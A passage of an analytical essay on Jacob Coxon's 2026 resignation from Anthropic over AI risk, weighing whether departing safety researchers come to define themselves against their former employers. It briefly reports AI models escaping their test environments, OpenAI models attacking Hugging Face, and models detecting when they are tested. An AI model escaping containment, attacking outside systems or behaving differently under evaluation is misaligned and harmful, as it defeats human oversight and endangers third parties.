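Coxon came closest to disidentification. When he wrote that "they" were gambling with "our" lives, he moved from the companies' side to the public's and described the companies as at least a threat. The rest of the thread is milder. He described Anthropic's staff as people who understood the stakes and believed that nobody else would act responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026),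 he considers Anthropic's efforts genuine, which suggests that he does not see the company as an enemy.

A clear case would read something like this invented line: "I was never one of them, and I will spend my life fighting what they are." None of the three wrote anything similar.

The rule will miss some people who do disidentify. An author is unlikely to discuss their self-concept in a short post about the end of the world, and one who wants to persuade former colleagues has good reason not to call them enemies. An author could also call them enemies for effect, without disidentifying. The three texts therefore neither establish disidentification nor rule it out.

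Coxon's later remark is more revealing than his thread. He said he had considered moving to a safety role, but "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", as Mint quotes him. Like the pacifist at the arms manufacturer, he would have become a kind of person he did not want to be if he had stayed. But since he objected to being complicit in the race, he may have disidentified with the race among AI companies, or with the industry running it, rather than with Anthropic in particular.

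### Coxon's path since 2023

According to the Hindustan Times profile, first published in the Wall Street Journal, Coxon read *Superintelligence* at school. In the book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. Coxon later studied mathematics at Cambridge and traded commodities. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for researchers who had not worked in AI before.

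DePue remembers Coxon as a "normal researcher" at the lab, with the usual concerns. A friend recalls trying and failing to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon says he noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, including Kokotajlo, but it "felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime," and he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

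In May 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious and more open about safety than OpenAI. That summer, AI models at both companies broke out of their test environments, and OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July and says he also took his concerns to his managers. Before he left, he met Kokotajlo, who told him resigning was the right decision.

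Coxon's public role then grew quickly. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted his thread, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), and several interviews followed. On October 5 he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, saying that the companies were being "extremely reckless" and that frontier development had to slow down.

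Coxon's signature, posts and testimony are records from the time, but they cover only the end of this story. Almost everything about his doubts comes from interviews he gave after resigning, which hindsight may have affected. DePue and the friend provide some independent support. Neither remembers him as an opponent of OpenAI, so if he has become one, he probably did so late. But they too were speaking in hindsight, when he had just become famous.

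Nobody has said publicly how Coxon's managers responded when he raised his concerns. If they dismissed him, that could have turned him from a worried employee into an opponent, as retaliation seems to do to whistleblowers. If they were sympathetic, his exit would look more like a disagreement about strategy. Kokotajlo's influence on him is also unclear. Hindustan Times reports that Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. If so, Kokotajlo strengthened a decision he had not caused. But Ebaugh's interviewees often described friends who encouraged their doubts long before they made up their minds.

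His testimony was somewhat harsher than his thread. In the September thread he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and in the October testimony he called them extremely reckless. But he also told the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", which suggests that he still counts himself among the people working on the problem, or at least among those who share it. A month is too short to show whether his identity is changing.

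His supporters and critics both call him a whistleblower, but he rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets. He told Axios that "doom" was a silly word and told Time that "doomer" was "kind of insane". Yet he told the Wall Street Journal that he was "definitely a doomer" if it meant someone who thinks that people will die unless they change course. That definition describes a belief about the future, which someone who had never worked at a lab could share.

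Kokotajlo has had a longer career as a critic. In June 2024 he helped organize an open letter asking AI companies to let current and former staff warn the public about risks. In 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development rapidly escapes human control. At the New York hearing he called for more transparency and a slowdown, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Reporters still introduce him as a former OpenAI researcher, two and a half years after he left. But he published AI forecasts before he joined OpenAI and makes his living from them now, so the company may matter more to his reputation than to his sense of who he is.

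### Other reasons for speaking out

Former staff may sound hostile just because they are now free to talk. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. Someone who read only his warnings could think he was hostile to the company.

Coxon likewise says he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private. The replies from Hubinger and Marks support him and also show that Anthropic's staff could express a fear of extinction without resigning. His freedom as a former employee may better explain his harsher sentences, since it would be much riskier for a current employee to write that her company was not acting responsibly.

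Inside information is a weaker explanation in his case. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He described, from daily experience, models that detect when people are testing them, but the companies had already reported such behaviour. His main complaint is about where the race will lead, although he had far more first-hand contact with his target than the disidentifiers in the NRA survey had with theirs.

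Former employees may also have held their views before they joined the labs. Coxon feared superintelligence before he worked on it. He says he has since become less confident that governments would step in. The Straits Times reports that he now believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government action or a coordinated slowdown. This objection would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI or any future company, so it fits a long-standing worry about AI better than a new identity as Anthropic's opponent.

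Career incentives more plausibly explain why Coxon would continue criticizing his former employer than why he started. He gave up a highly paid career to publish his posts, and he could not have known that they would succeed. Gizmodo remarks that he will have far more choices than he had a week before he resigned, and he told Wired that he might produce "independent commentary" on AI or work for an auditing or regulatory body. Once journalists and legislators want to hear from a critic, he gains little from announcing that his old employer has improved.

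Sharma does not seem to have been seeking attention. He said he would write and study poetry, and according to PC Gamer he wanted to become "invisible".

Some AI enthusiasts think Coxon's resignation was part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Hindustan Times reports that nonprofit researchers quickly amplified his statements, and that some of their groups have funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The newspaper exclusive also shows that he planned the publicity. Neither the planning nor the amplification shows that anyone else decided he should resign.

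Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, ABC7 reports. More senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, according to an analysis in Fortune (2026). Coxon attributed the difference in attention to timing, because the models' escapes were fresh in readers' minds. The fame of his resignation therefore does not show how strongly he opposes Anthropic or how many of his colleagues agree with him.

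### The people who left quietly

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many safety staff resign. The best-known estimate comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and had about 16 left. He thought those who left were giving up individually rather than coordinating their departures.

The estimate has obvious problems. Kokotajlo was already a prominent critic and no longer worked there. A team shrinking by 14 also does not mean that 14 people resigned, because some may have moved to other teams and new people may have joined. But if the figures are even roughly right, most departures did not make headlines. The people who left quietly could have felt anything from continued pride to fury, and nobody seems to have asked them.

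Joe Benton's case illustrates how much the public record depends on publicity. Benton was a safety researcher at Anthropic and Coxon was not, but Coxon became the face of AI safety. The two had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad before they worked at Anthropic. Benton left the company's safety team in late August 2026, about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He was therefore no longer an employee when he agreed with Coxon's account. He later wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this".

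Coxon left OpenAI for a rival earlier in 2026, apparently without any public statement, so anyone classifying departures that spring would have recorded an ordinary change of job. By September he was accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Even the famous departures are less hostile than their reputation suggests. PC Gamer quotes an observer, Michal Podlewski, who joked that the AI safety resignation letter has become a literary genre. His examples include Sutskever, who praised OpenAI as he left, and John Schulman, another co-founder, who moved to Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI had already withdrawn its non-disparagement terms when Schulman wrote that he was not leaving because of any lack of support for alignment research there. Readers who expect safety researchers to accuse the company they are leaving may read an accusation into any farewell.

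Nolan observes that former staff had aimed most of their public rebukes at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided them until Coxon resigned. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about. They may also have been more willing to excuse a company that presented itself as the most concerned with safety, or they may have joined too recently to have left in large numbers.

### How the companies replied

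The companies have rarely treated these critics as enemies. When Leike resigned in 2024, Altman thanked him for his work, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and promised that the company would do it. This made Leike sound like a colleague pressing for substantial improvements, which may be how he saw himself.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on Coxon's posts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

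Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to take part in the New York City Council's hearing on AI risks only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, Menin said. She asked their representatives to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer, answering for OpenAI, said it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company welcomed "smart regulation", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*.

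These replies accept most of what the critics say about the danger but leave the accusation of recklessness largely unanswered. Agreeing may also have been a good tactic, because it makes a dispute harder to sustain.

Coxon kept criticizing the companies after their leaders endorsed a slowdown. The executives had only agreed to a goal, and a coordinated slowdown still faced serious obstacles, so he had good reason to keep up the pressure whether or not he saw himself as their opponent. His continued criticism is therefore weak evidence that he defines himself against them. His reaction to a slowdown that outsiders could verify would be much more informative.
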